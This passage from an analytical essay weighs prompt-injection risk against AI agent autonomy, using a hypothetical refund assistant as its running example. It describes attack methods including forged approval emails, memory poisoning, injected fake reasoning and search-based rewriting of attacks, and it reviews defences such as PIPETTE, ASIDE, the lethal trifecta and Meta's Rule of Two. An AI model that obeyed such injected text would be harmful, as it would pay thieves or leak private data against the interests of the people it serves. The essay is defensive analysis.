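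Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the ones they missed. When a hidden defect came straight after an obvious failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct result came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. The numbers are small, but a single correct result may have been enough to make people less careful.

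Nobody in this study was trying to deceive the reviewers, and a defect in a program is different from a forged claim. But both studies suggest that the refund assistant should rarely ask for confirmation, and should ask someone who knows about refunds and has time to check. Asking an employee to confirm every €12 train fare would probably get them into the habit of clicking "yes". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

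### One attack against a thousand agents

Suppose all the layers together let through 0.1% of hostile emails. This sounds safe, but a busy company may receive many such emails. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 10,000 hostile emails, at least one success is almost certain, and the company should expect about ten.

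The calculation treats each email as an independent attempt, but an attacker can often practise first. If thousands of companies use the same assistant, a thief can buy a copy and try 1,000 different emails on it. The chance that at least one works is again 63%. The thief can then send that email to every company that uses the assistant. If the email works reliably, each company's chance of losing money is close to 100%, even though a test of randomly chosen attacks would still give a success rate of 0.1%.

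In practice an attack won't work everywhere, because models choose their words partly at random and companies give them different instructions and tools. But an email that works only half the time succeeds 500 times as often as the 0.1% figure suggests.

Identical copies also help the defender, since a developer who learns of an attack can protect every customer with one update. The damage then depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Fogel, the OWASP contributor, as saying that attacks can unfold in minutes or hours, so monitoring has to work as fast as the agents do. A weekly review of the accounts would find the missing money too late to protect the other companies.

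The number of malicious injection attempts may also be growing. A sponsored article in SC Media cites a Google study that found 32% more of them on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. Many of these attempts may have had no chance of working.

### Why the size of the loss matters so much

The expected loss from injection is the number of hostile texts the agent reads, multiplied by the share that succeed and by the average loss from each success. Suppose the refund assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs €5,000. The company can expect to lose 1,000 × 0.01 × €5,000 = €50,000 a year. It could reduce this in two ways:

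- A model that is ten times harder to fool would lower the expected loss to €5,000.
- A limit of €80 per payment, with the same model, would lower it to €800.

The gap widens if a thief finds an email that works half the time. However good the model looked in tests, 500 successful emails would cost €2.5 million without the limit and €40,000 with it. If the company also allows no more than €1,000 a month in payments that nobody has checked, it can't lose more than €12,000 a year this way, even if every hostile email succeeds.

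The main advantage of a cap is that a company can choose it, whereas it can only estimate how often attacks will succeed. Payment software can also enforce a cap without understanding any emails. A cap on single payments isn't enough, because a thief can send many small claims. With a cap on the total, honest claimants have to wait for a person once the allowance runs out, and a thief could use it up on purpose.

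Being able to reverse an action also limits the damage. If a company waits a day before sending each refund, its staff have time to cancel a suspicious one, and claimants will hardly notice the delay. Backups let the company restore deleted files. But it can't cap the harm from a leaked salary file at €80, or make a stranger forget what the file said. The company can limit which files the assistant may open, but it can't do much to protect the ones the assistant needs. As SC Media points out, a sandbox won't stop an agent that has both secrets and internet access from leaking the secrets.

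A company can also start from the loss it is willing to accept. If it can tolerate losing €10,000 a year and receives 1,000 hostile emails in that time, it can afford to lose an average of €100 per successful attack when 10% succeed, €1,000 when 1% do, and €10,000 when 0.1% do. So the limit on the assistant's autonomy rises as its defences improve. David C also wants organisations to manage injection as a risk through design and operation, and warns them to be wary of products that claim to stop it.

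An average is a bad guide to very large losses, though. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing €100 million in a year also averages €10,000, but most companies couldn't survive the loss. The third premise is most convincing for actions that could cause enormous damage that nobody can cap or undo.

### Employees fall for fraud too

The strongest objection to the third premise is that companies already accept this kind of risk from people. Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation in California for *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent them simulated phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. A typical email fooled about 10% of its recipients. The least convincing fooled 1–2%, and the most convincing fooled more than 30%.

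During the study, more than 56% of the employees clicked at least once. That is close to the 57% expected if each person received eight emails and had an independent 10% chance of clicking on each. SC Media UK's *Research* reports that more than a quarter of the staff failed at least twice and that one person fell for every email. Training people right after they clicked lowered the average failure rate by only 2%.

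The best models in the injection tests failed far less than 10% of the time, but their failure rates aren't comparable with phishing click rates. An employee who clicks a link hasn't yet paid anyone or revealed a password, while a successful injection usually meant that the agent had carried out the harmful action. Skilled attackers also wrote many of the injections to target particular models. The phishing study does show that employers accept staff who can be fooled, since hardly any would respond to its results by taking away everyone's email.

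Employers instead limit what a mistake can cost. Many require a second person to approve large payments. They can also insure against fraud, and someone who paid by card can often ask the bank to reverse a fraudulent charge (a chargeback). Contracts and the law determine who bears the remaining loss. The refund limits in OpenAI's comparison with customer-support workers also limit the cost of a mistake.

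Most of these safeguards would work equally well if an AI agent made the payment. A payment limit doesn't depend on who asks for the payment, and a bank can reverse a fraudulent charge whoever made it. But a second signature helps only if the second signer checks something the first did not, because two accountants who rely on the same forged invoice will make the same mistake.

### Where an agent is a different kind of risk

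An agent can do more damage than a clerk before anyone notices. A clerk might process a few dozen refunds in a day, and a colleague may ask why so many are going to one bank. An agent could process thousands in an hour. A company can limit the number of payments an agent makes per hour, but this gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

Identical copies of a model are harder to deal with because an attack that fools one will probably fool many others. A phishing email that fools 10% of a company's staff leaves 90% who may report it. Identical copies could also make insurance more expensive. Insurers can cover fraud at one company with premiums from many others because the losses mostly happen separately, but a single attack on a popular model could hit thousands of customers in the same week. However, developers can improve every copy at once. Training barely helped the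 employees in the phishing study, whereas attacks on Anthropic's browser agent became several times less successful from one model to the next.

Attackers can also retry more easily against an AI assistant than against a person. A clerk who gets a hundred odd requests from the same sender will become suspicious. An assistant that starts each email with a fresh context, as some containment designs require, has no record of the other 99. Ordinary software can keep count and lock out the sender. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But a company's lockout can't stop attackers from practising on their own copy of the assistant.

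Finally, a clerk who is careless with money may lose her job, and one who helps a thief may go to prison, but neither threat deters an agent. The company that uses the agent and the developer that sells it can still be liable, and they choose the safeguards. If the contract leaves the whole loss with the company, the developer has less reason to prevent it. Accountability also gives limited protection with human clerks, because an honest clerk who believes a forged approval doesn't know she is doing anything wrong.

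These differences are good reasons to give an agent a lower limit than a clerk who is fooled equally often, especially if many companies use the same model, but weak reasons to forbid small payments that the company can cap, delay and count. The third premise is probably true for the largest and least reversible actions, such as emptying the company's main account or deleting its only backup, though a sensible company wouldn't let one clerk do those things alone either.

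## Whether future models and architectures could remove the weakness

Payment limits and second signatures help a company use an assistant that some emails can fool. The argument's fourth premise is that some emails will always be able to fool assistants, because the first three premises will stay true as technology changes. Four developments could prove this wrong: better training, models that represent untrusted text differently, more capable models, and messages whose sender an agent can verify.

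### Training models to resist injection

Wallace and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that developers train models to rank their inputs by source, called the ranking the instruction hierarchy. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe three ways of training a model to ignore injections:

- StruQ gives the model a text containing an injection, together with the action that would be right if the injection weren't there. The model learns to copy that action.
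- SecAlign gives the model two responses, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injection. The model learns to prefer the first.
- In reinforcement learning, the model acts for itself. It earns a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise.

All three need examples of attacks. Developers can train a second model to write them, as OpenAI does for Atlas, but training on a large supply of working attacks doesn't necessarily make a model safer. A study by He and colleagues compared two published attack programs on a small model, Qwen3 4B, using 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the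 copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 test tasks, and the other copy in only 11.

The likely reason is that PISmith had found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, and reworded them thousands of times. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons. Each comparison used 40 tasks, so this is only suggestive, but it fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to match known attacks instead of recognising where a text came from.

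PIPETTE, the researchers' method, therefore rewards the attacking model for finding varied attacks. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and software compares the description with a growing catalogue of known tricks. The less of an attack these tricks explain, the more extra reward it earns.

The agent then learns to make two checks before it acts. It looks for any attempt to redirect it in the text it has just read, and it confirms that every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. Training also scores each word the agent writes, by comparing how likely the agent would be to write it under two different hints:

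score = log (probability when told to ignore the injection ÷ probability when told to obey it)

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the score is log 6, or about 1.8, which counts in the word's favour. A word that is more typical of obeying gets a negative score. Scoring each word is more informative than giving a single reward for the whole task, which is 0 both when the agent obeys the injection and when it gives up out of caution. Agents can easily learn to give up. In one comparison, training Llama 3.1 8B to copy correct actions cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 40.2% to 15.5%.

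The table shows results on AgentDojo before and after PIPETTE training. The last column gives results for the more successful of two attacks that revised their text up to about 250 times per case.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of revised attacks on 40 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% → 41.2% | 13.5% → 0.4% | 17.5% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.9% → 65.0% | 33.3% → 0.5% | – |
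| Qwen3.6 27B | 93.8% → 92.8% | 17.7% → 0.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.5% → 49.5% | 47.3% → 2.2% | 92.5% → 10.0% |

The last row also tests the instruction hierarchy, because OpenAI built it into GPT-OSS-20B. With only that protection, the revised attacks succeeded in 37 of the 40 cases, compared with four after PIPETTE training.

According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3 4B. A random selection of tasks might have given lower rates. But the attacker was weak. It used a model with only 4 billion parameters to revise its attacks, and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues had used the same kind of search to beat SecAlign 96% of the time, but this attacker succeeded only 12.5% of the time against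 a version of SecAlign on Llama 3.1 8B. A stronger attacker would probably do better against PIPETTE too, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise the rates. They also trained each agent only once, so they could have missed weaknesses that the training created.

Training like this could undermine the third premise. If attacks succeed a tenth as often, the expected loss also falls to a tenth, unless attackers try harder. The agents in the table also still did their ordinary work. The first premise still holds, because every model tested against revised attacks failed to resist at least one of them. Training also doesn't stop the refund email attack. The employee told the assistant to deal with refund claims, so paying a false claim serves a goal the user authorised and passes the second check.

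### Different representations for instructions and data

Even after training, a model has to infer who wrote a text, such as an email, from the text itself, and Ye and colleagues found that models rely on style to do this. The software around the model can usually identify the source because it fetched the email. It could pass that information to the model in a form that no email can imitate.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models distinguish instructions from the text they are supposed to process. The test placed a harmless extra instruction, called a probe, in either the user's instructions or that text. A model passes if it carries out the probe when it is in the instructions and ignores it when it is in the text. None of nine leading models did this reliably. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model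 that did so and was still useful.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, then changed the model itself. ASIDE rotates the list of numbers that represents a word if the word is part of the data:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

For example, (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The software rotates words based on where they came from, so an attacker can't prevent the rotation by changing what they write. The model then needs some ordinary training to learn to use the rotated words, but that training doesn't have to include any attacks.

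Across six models, ASIDE raised the separation score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points. Qwen3 8B's score, for instance, rose from 45.3% to 71.4%. On a benchmark of injections hidden in ordinary text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers removed it from the injected words, and the model followed the injections almost twice as often.

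This removes the first step in the proof by Pant and colleagues, which assumed that trusted and untrusted words look the same to the model. But a model may recognize where a word came from and still follow it as an instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making labels that mark a word's source "semantically effective rather than merely decorative." In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier reading the model's internal representations could distinguish instructions from data perfectly at the start of processing. Yet 41.3% of attacks in one set succeeded, barely fewer than the 43.3% that succeeded against the ordinary version. On Qwen3 8B, the same change cut the rate from 47.0% to 8.1%.

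All of these attacks were also fixed in advance, and each test was a single exchange with no tools. Later designs have faced harder tests. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and adds small trained components that adjust its internal state wherever it processes marked text. The mark means roughly "do not execute instructions in this span". The components act at every layer except the first, whereas ASIDE acts only once, at the start.

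| Test of Qwen3.5 9B | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Separation score (higher is better) | 24.3% | 98.8% |
| Fixed attacks on AgentDojo | 12.8% | 0% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote | 97% | 10.8% |

An attacker who could inspect the model's internal workings succeeded in 72% of 50 cases. After Penman trained the added components on such attacks, the rate fell to 14%. No text can create or remove the mark, but text can still affect how the model reacts to it, and the attacker exploited this. A company that keeps its model secret is safer from this kind of attack than one that uses a public model.

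Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build the source of each word into attention, the step in which a model decides how much each earlier word should influence the current one. In an ordinary model, this influence depends on a score that the model computes from the two words' internal representations. Zhang and colleagues add a number that depends on the two sources:

new score = ordinary score + b(source of current word, source of earlier word)

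Each word comes from the developer, the model itself, the user or the outside world. Training makes b strongly negative when the model is writing and the earlier word came from outside. A word's share of the influence is proportional to e raised to its score, so adding a b of −3 would cut the word's weight before rescaling to about a twentieth. But an attacker whose words scored 3 points higher before b was added would cancel the effect. Zhang and colleagues report that fixed attacks almost never succeed, and say their design also withstands attacks optimised against it with full knowledge of the model.

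A designer could go further and set b to minus infinity, so that outside text had no influence on the model's decisions. Pant and colleagues list such a design among those their theorem doesn't cover. But the refund assistant then couldn't read a refund claim. Any setting that lets the model use the email also lets the email influence its decisions, and the designer has to rely on training to make that influence the right kind.

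Deciding which text to mark as data is also hard. An agent may need to follow a project's configuration file or the setup instructions that come with a program. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that files that teach an agent a new skill consist of instructions by design. If the software marks all such files as data, the agent can't do the work, and if it exempts them, an attacker can write one. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this kind, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once.

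None of these designs guarantees that an injection will fail. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about its own defence inside the model, which held in 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. No attacker in its tests could authorise an action, but only because software outside the model controlled authorisation. But researchers have worked on separate representations for only a few years, mostly by modifying small existing models. Nobody has yet shown how a large model would behave if its developer trained it from the start with the source of every word marked.

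### More capable models

A more capable model might detect that a refund for a local train journey would go to a bank account on another continent. OpenAI expects better judgement of this kind to help. But a more capable model can also do more of what an attacker wants, and people give it more to read.

Comparing model generations doesn't show which effect is larger. Newer models from the same developer have mostly been harder to hijack, but developers also trained them against injection, so the improvement can't be attributed to capability alone. In the public contest that compared models from many developers, capability was only weakly related to resistance.

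Results from the PIPETTE study suggest one reason why the relation is weak. Before the extra training, Qwen3.6 27B completed 93.8% of ordinary tasks, and fixed attacks succeeded against it about half as often as against the much smaller Qwen3 4B. Yet revised attacks succeeded against it in 70% of the hard cases, compared with only 17.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, which completed less than half of its ordinary tasks. Llama may have been safer partly because it often failed at the attacker's task too. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but a company that upgrades from a weak model to a strong one could lose this accidental protection.

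Strong models can also be easy to fool on less familiar tests. Penman cites results from PIArena, a set of tests that hides injections in passages a model uses to answer questions. Frontier models, including some that their developers had trained to resist injections, followed the injected instructions in 31% to 92% of cases.

New abilities can also open new routes of attack. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which usually improves the answer and sometimes helps against injection, as it did for Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding test. But when Ye and colleagues wrote false reasoning in a model's own style and put it in user messages or tool results, the models treated it as their own. These attacks succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, while the same requests without the false reasoning almost never worked.

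Long memory can also help both the agent and the attacker. An assistant with a year of stored correspondence might have evidence that the claimant hasn't travelled since spring. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect future agents to use such history to check claims, but they warn that an attacker can plant something early and exploit it later. For example, a stranger might write in March that the department head has delegated all approvals to a colleague, and then in June send a claim marked as approved by that colleague. If the assistant has stored the first email as fact, the claim looks better supported than it would to an assistant with no memory.

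Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably defeat the first premise, though it may make some attacks rarer. It helps most when the assistant has evidence that contradicts the lie.

### Signed messages between agents

An assistant would have such evidence more often if agents signed all their messages, not just individual approvals. The recipient's software would check each signature against a public key it already holds for the sender. It could then show the assistant that an invoice came from a particular supplier, using a label that no message can imitate.

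Accepting only signed messages as the user's own would have stopped the forged permissions that worked best against Claude in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, because the software would have treated each forgery as an email from a stranger.

A signed statement can also give limited permission. For example, the department head could sign a statement that the travel office's agent may approve refunds of up to €300 until the end of December. The payment software can check the signature, the amount and the date, so the language model doesn't have to judge them. This removes some of the pairs of identical situations that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem depends on.

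But a signature identifies the agent that sent a message, even if someone else influenced what the message says. If a web page hijacks a travel agency's agent, the agent can pass the injection on to its customers with a valid signature. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and the recipients may be more likely to obey the agent than they would be to obey the web page. To guard against this, each agent would have to pass on a record of the sources behind its message, and every company in the chain would have to keep that record honestly.

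Someone also has to establish an identity before it can be verified. A company that gets its first invoice from a new supplier may have no trustworthy copy of the supplier's public key. If the key arrives in the same email as the bank account details, a thief could have supplied both. Someone still has to phone the supplier before the first payment, but later invoices can be verified with the same key.

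Much of what agents read comes from people the user has no relationship with. Proof that J. Smith wrote a product review doesn't tell a shopping agent whether J. Smith is honest. Proof of identity may still deter some attackers, because a site can block a known cheat and the police can look for one. But a real employee can invent an approval and send it under their own name with a valid signature.

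### Three older weaknesses

Engineers have fixed similar confusions between data and commands before, although none of those cases is fully comparable to language models.

SQL injection became less common after programming tools made the parameterised query the default, so that writing an unsafe query took extra effort. Common agent toolkits could similarly mark outside text and block risky calls by default, which would make many companies safer without requiring them to understand the problem. But the defence would still be partial, because a language model only tends to follow such marks, whereas a database always enforces the boundary between command and value.

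In the mid-twentieth century, American long-distance telephone exchanges signalled to each other with tones on the same line that carried the conversation. Callers discovered that a tone of 2,600 hertz made the exchange treat the line as idle, after which they could send their own signals and make calls without paying. From the 1970s, telephone companies solved this problem by moving the signals to a separate data network that callers' tones couldn't reach.

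This worked because an exchange doesn't have to understand a conversation to connect it. But the refund assistant has to understand the email, so a separate channel for the employee's instructions can't stop the email from influencing it. The telephone network's later signalling system also introduced a new weakness, because it trusted every operator connected to it. In 2014 researchers demonstrated that someone with access could track phones and intercept calls. Agents that trust every signed message from other agents could have the same problem.

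The third case, the buffer overflow, is closer to the way a language model works, because computers keep programs and data in the same memory. An attacker sends a program more data than it has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites the neighboring memory. If the attacker chooses the data well, the computer runs part of it as code. Pant and colleagues trace the problem to the 1970s and say that containing it took about three decades of partial measures. These included hidden values that reveal an overwrite, introduced in 1998, and processors that do not run code from areas marked as data, introduced in 2003. Eventually programmers adopted memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust, which prevent this kind of error in ordinary code.

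Penman compares the "do not execute" mark to the processor feature of 2003. The comparison is apt, partly because that feature didn't end the attacks. Attackers stopped sending their own code and strung together pieces of code already in the program, which the processor still ran. The refund email works similarly. It contains no command for a mark to neutralise, and relies on a payment the assistant already has permission to make.

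Memory-safe languages prevent buffer overflows more thoroughly because they enforce an exact rule, that a program may write only inside the space it has reserved. No equally exact rule exists for how an email may influence a decision. "Please pay this by Friday" is an instruction, a fact about what the sender wants and possibly a good reason to pay by Friday. No proof or experiment so far rules out a future model that always treats such a sentence as information and never as an order. The fourth premise is therefore unproven where it concerns the mixing of instructions and data, which is a feature of present designs. But the history of buffer overflows suggests that replacing these designs could take decades, so the limit could still last long enough to matter to anyone deciding what to delegate now.

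None of the three remedies ensured that the data was true, however. A database with parameterised queries will still store a thief's account number, a modern telephone exchange will still connect a fraudster's call, and a payment program written in Rust will still pay a false invoice, even if it has no memory errors. An assistant that never mistook an email for an instruction would still have to decide whether the department head had approved the refund, and the email would be no better as evidence than it is today.

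## What a realistic limit on agent autonomy looks like

As long as some emails can fool an agent, the company that runs it has to decide how much to let it do. No single level of autonomy suits every agent, because the risk also depends on what the agent reads and what it can reach. Suppose two refund assistants can both make payments without approval. One reads only the expense system, which claimants can't edit, and the other reads email from anyone, so only the second would read a thief's message. The company could make that assistant safer by cutting off its access to email or to the payment account, or by requiring approval for payments. Each change would make the assistant less useful in a different way.

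### The lethal trifecta

Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication is a rule of thumb about data theft. The attacker needs untrusted content to get an instruction to the agent and external communication to receive the private data. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails, even if the model is easily fooled.

The refund assistant has access to private data in company files, reads untrusted content in claimants' emails, and can send information out in its replies. The company could block its access to the files, limit it to entries in the expense system, or have it leave its replies as drafts for the employee to send. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the ability to send information out is usually the easiest of the three to restrict without making an agent much less useful.

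But it can be hard to find every external connection. An agent can send data out by loading an image, opening a web address, or showing a link that the user then clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including some from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, in which researchers reported such attacks between 2023 and mid-2025. The makers fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way the data got out. They can't do the same for users who connect tools from several suppliers, since one tool may read private files while another can open any web address.

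The trifecta doesn't cover the refund fraud. A thief who wants €80 doesn't need to steal data, so an assistant with no access to private files could still pay the false claim.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers harmful actions as well as leaks. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
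- C: it can change state (for example, by making a payment or deleting a file) or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email agent, but the three solutions it gives also fit the refund assistant. Without A, the assistant reads only the expense system and mail from trusted senders, and it can pay claims without a person's approval. Without B, it can answer anyone's questions about the published travel policy but can't open company files or the payment account. With C restricted, it can read everything, but a person approves each payment and each reply to a stranger.

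If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires approval by a person or "another reliable means of validation". Software that pays only approved claims, and only into accounts on file, would arguably qualify. The assistant could then pay refunds without asking anyone and still follow the rule.

An agent's combination of properties can also change during a session if the changes happen in a safe order. Meta describes an agent that first browses the internet with no access to internal systems. Software then permanently disables the agent's external communication before giving it access to those systems. The agent may have read a hostile instruction on a web page, but it can no longer send anything out. This agrees with Dongol's result that tools must be removed before the agent reads the secrets.

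Meta presents the rule as necessary only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, so it isn't claiming that the limit is permanent.

### When two properties are enough

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta had left out harmful actions. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe", even though an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user's security. An agent without B can therefore act only where little is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk".

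If the company takes away the refund assistant's private files but leaves its payment tool, the assistant has only two of the trifecta's properties and can still lose the company money. Under Ayzenberg's definition, the payment account is a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three of Meta's properties and needs supervision. A broad definition of "sensitive" makes the rule safer, but fewer useful agents can satisfy it.

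An agent with A and B can also cause losses. Suppose the assistant reads emails and files but can only write summaries for the employee. A hostile email might get it to report that the department head has approved a claim, and the employee might then pay it. The rule doesn't address what Meta considers less serious effects of injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answers, but here the misinformation leads directly to the fraud. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, is probably right that attacks can work with only two properties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he called the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" rather than complete defences.

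Both rules also apply regardless of how much money is at stake. An agent with a prepaid card holding €10 has the same properties as one that controls the company's main account.

### Reading with the writer's privileges

The rule that David C passed on from Willison's exchange with Baibhav Bista is stricter. While an agent processes text from someone, it may do only what that person may do. Applied to refunds, the rule might work like this:

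| Whose text the assistant has read | What that person may do | What the assistant may then do |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Submit a claim | Record the claim as unapproved and send a standard receipt |
| An employee whose identity the software has verified | Submit claims and see their own records | Also answer questions about that employee's claims |
| A department head whose identity the software has verified | Approve the department's claims | Also mark those claims as approved |

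None of these people is allowed to pay out the company's money, so the assistant can't either while it is working on their emails. It has to make the payment in a new session, where it reads only the list of approved claims. If it reads text from two people in one session, it should presumably have only the privileges they share, much as FIDES combines two lists of permitted readers.

The company loses very little from this division, because it never needed to let a stranger's email authorise a payment. The division limits agents more in other jobs. Suppose an agent compares offers from five suppliers and orders from the cheapest. No supplier may place an order on the company's behalf, so an agent that has read their offers can't place one either. It could recommend an offer to a person, or pass the prices to ordinary software that picks the lowest. But if the choice depends on judging what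 the suppliers wrote, the rule takes away the authority the agent needs for the job.

The software must also track who wrote each piece of text. An employee may forward a stranger's email or paste part of it into their own message. If the software treats the whole message as the employee's, the stranger gains the employee's privileges.

### Measuring autonomy by interruptions

These rules determine whether an agent needs supervision but not how much. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, measured the amount with two figures. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of times a person has to step in, counted over the tasks that the agent completes. The other figure is the task completion rate with at most k interventions:

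TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions ÷ all tasks

Suppose an agent gets ten tasks. It completes four without asking, three with one approval each and one with five, and fails the other two. Its load is 3 × 1 + 5 = 8. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 70% and TCR@5 is 80%. TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone, and the rate with unlimited interventions is the ordinary completion rate.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made containment look too costly. Those studies measured contained agents by the tasks they completed alone, but compared them with undefended agents that needed no approval for anything. Companies that worry about injection rarely give an undefended agent that much freedom. They usually make it ask before each consequential action, and under that condition it can finish very little alone. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, the completion rates without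 any approvals were:

| Agent | When it has to ask | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | When an action breaks a rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | When an action breaks a rule | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | When an action breaks a rule | 59.1% |

Prudentia is a version of FIDES whose model is given the security rules. Before opening hidden text, the model has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. It can then open the text and accept the restrictions that follow, or ask the user to endorse the text as trustworthy. If no consequential action follows, opening the text without endorsement is better because it doesn't interrupt the user.

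The researchers illustrate the benefit of endorsement with an email that contains a ten-item to-do list. If the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve each item, for a load of 10. With endorsement, the load is 1. If the limit is one intervention per task, only the run with endorsement counts as a success.

Whether the agent may disclose a secret depends on who will receive it and why. Kolluri and colleagues therefore decided against a similar shortcut here, and Prudentia prompts the user about each disclosure separately.

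With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 interventions across AgentDojo, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini the gap in interventions was much smaller, at roughly 17 against 18.8. The ordinary agent needed 48.2. On WASP, the test with simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, the ordinary agent needed between one and nearly four approvals per task, while Prudentia needed none.

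These counts depend on correct labels and rules, and on a trustworthy user, planning model and set of tools. They also come from runs without attacks, in which Kolluri and colleagues assume the user would approve every request. During an attack, the user might get more requests and would have to refuse the right ones. The load includes only completed tasks, so it can be lower for an agent that fails the tasks needing the most help.

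Each intervention also counts the same in the figures, whether the user is confirming a train fare or a transfer of €5 million. A low load therefore does not prove that an agent has a suitable amount of autonomy. Human approval can also catch the model's own mistakes, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that label checks can replace it only as a defence against attacks.

### Five deployments compared

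The evidence supports different limits for different jobs, but companies can't determine the right limit from a benchmark. The last column of this table contains judgements, and a company with unusual data or unusually determined attackers should set stricter limits.

| Deployment | Exposure to untrusted content | Worst loss from an injection | Can the company undo it? | Judgement: autonomy that present evidence supports |
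|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in a sandbox | Medium to high: packages, documentation, bug reports | Damaged or leaked code, or a hidden flaw in the product | Damage yes, with backups; leaks no | Hours of unattended work with restricted network access and no real passwords; review before release |
| Read-only research | Very high: any web page | A false report, or a leak of what the user typed | Usually, if someone notices before acting on it | Unattended searching without private files or logged-in accounts; people check sources for important decisions |
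| Handling email | High: anyone can write | Leaked correspondence, or harmful messages in the user's name | Mostly no | Sorting, summarising and drafting unasked; standard replies unasked; approval for other messages to outsiders |
| Buying on the web | High: shop pages and reviews | Money up to the card's limit, and personal details | Money often; details no | Small purchases from chosen shops under a total cap; approval for the rest |
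| Payments or infrastructure | Varies: invoices, support requests, system logs | The main account, or the systems the business runs on | Often no | Small capped payments of approved claims to accounts on file; otherwise only proposals, which a person checks against independent records |

Willison would object to any limit based on how seldom attacks succeed. *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers should learn from Victorian bridge-builders, who built in a margin of safety because they couldn't rely on the quality of their iron. Willison agrees with much of this but thinks it is the wrong approach to security, where "99% is a failing grade". Unlike a flaw in iron, an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that work. The judgements in the table therefore rely mainly on sandboxes, caps and restricted connections, which still limit the loss after a successful attack. Low success rates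 suggest there will be fewer losses within those limits.

The same model could work under any of the five sets of limits. A coding agent belongs in the first row only while it stays in its sandbox. If a programmer gives it the passwords to the company's live systems, it belongs in the last row, even though it is still writing code. Willison advises giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals them can do little damage.

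For research agents, Meta likewise recommends a browser in a restrictive sandbox with no logged-in sessions. The main private information at risk is then the user's question. If that question describes a planned takeover of another company, it may be too sensitive to give to an agent that can browse freely.

Email is harder because the job requires an agent to read strangers' messages, see private correspondence and send replies. The proposed limit removes most of the agent's freedom to send messages but still lets it sort and draft, which probably saves the most time. Standard replies are safer because an attacker can influence only which one the agent sends. But an attacker could still learn something from that choice, so a company shouldn't use standard replies for sensitive facts.

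The table is more permissive about purchases than Meta, whose hypothetical travel assistant asks the user to confirm every reservation and deposit. A total cap limits the loss from a bad purchase, and shops or banks will often refund the money. But a non-refundable flight could use up the whole cap, so it might be sensible to set a €50 cap for household goods and require approval for every flight.

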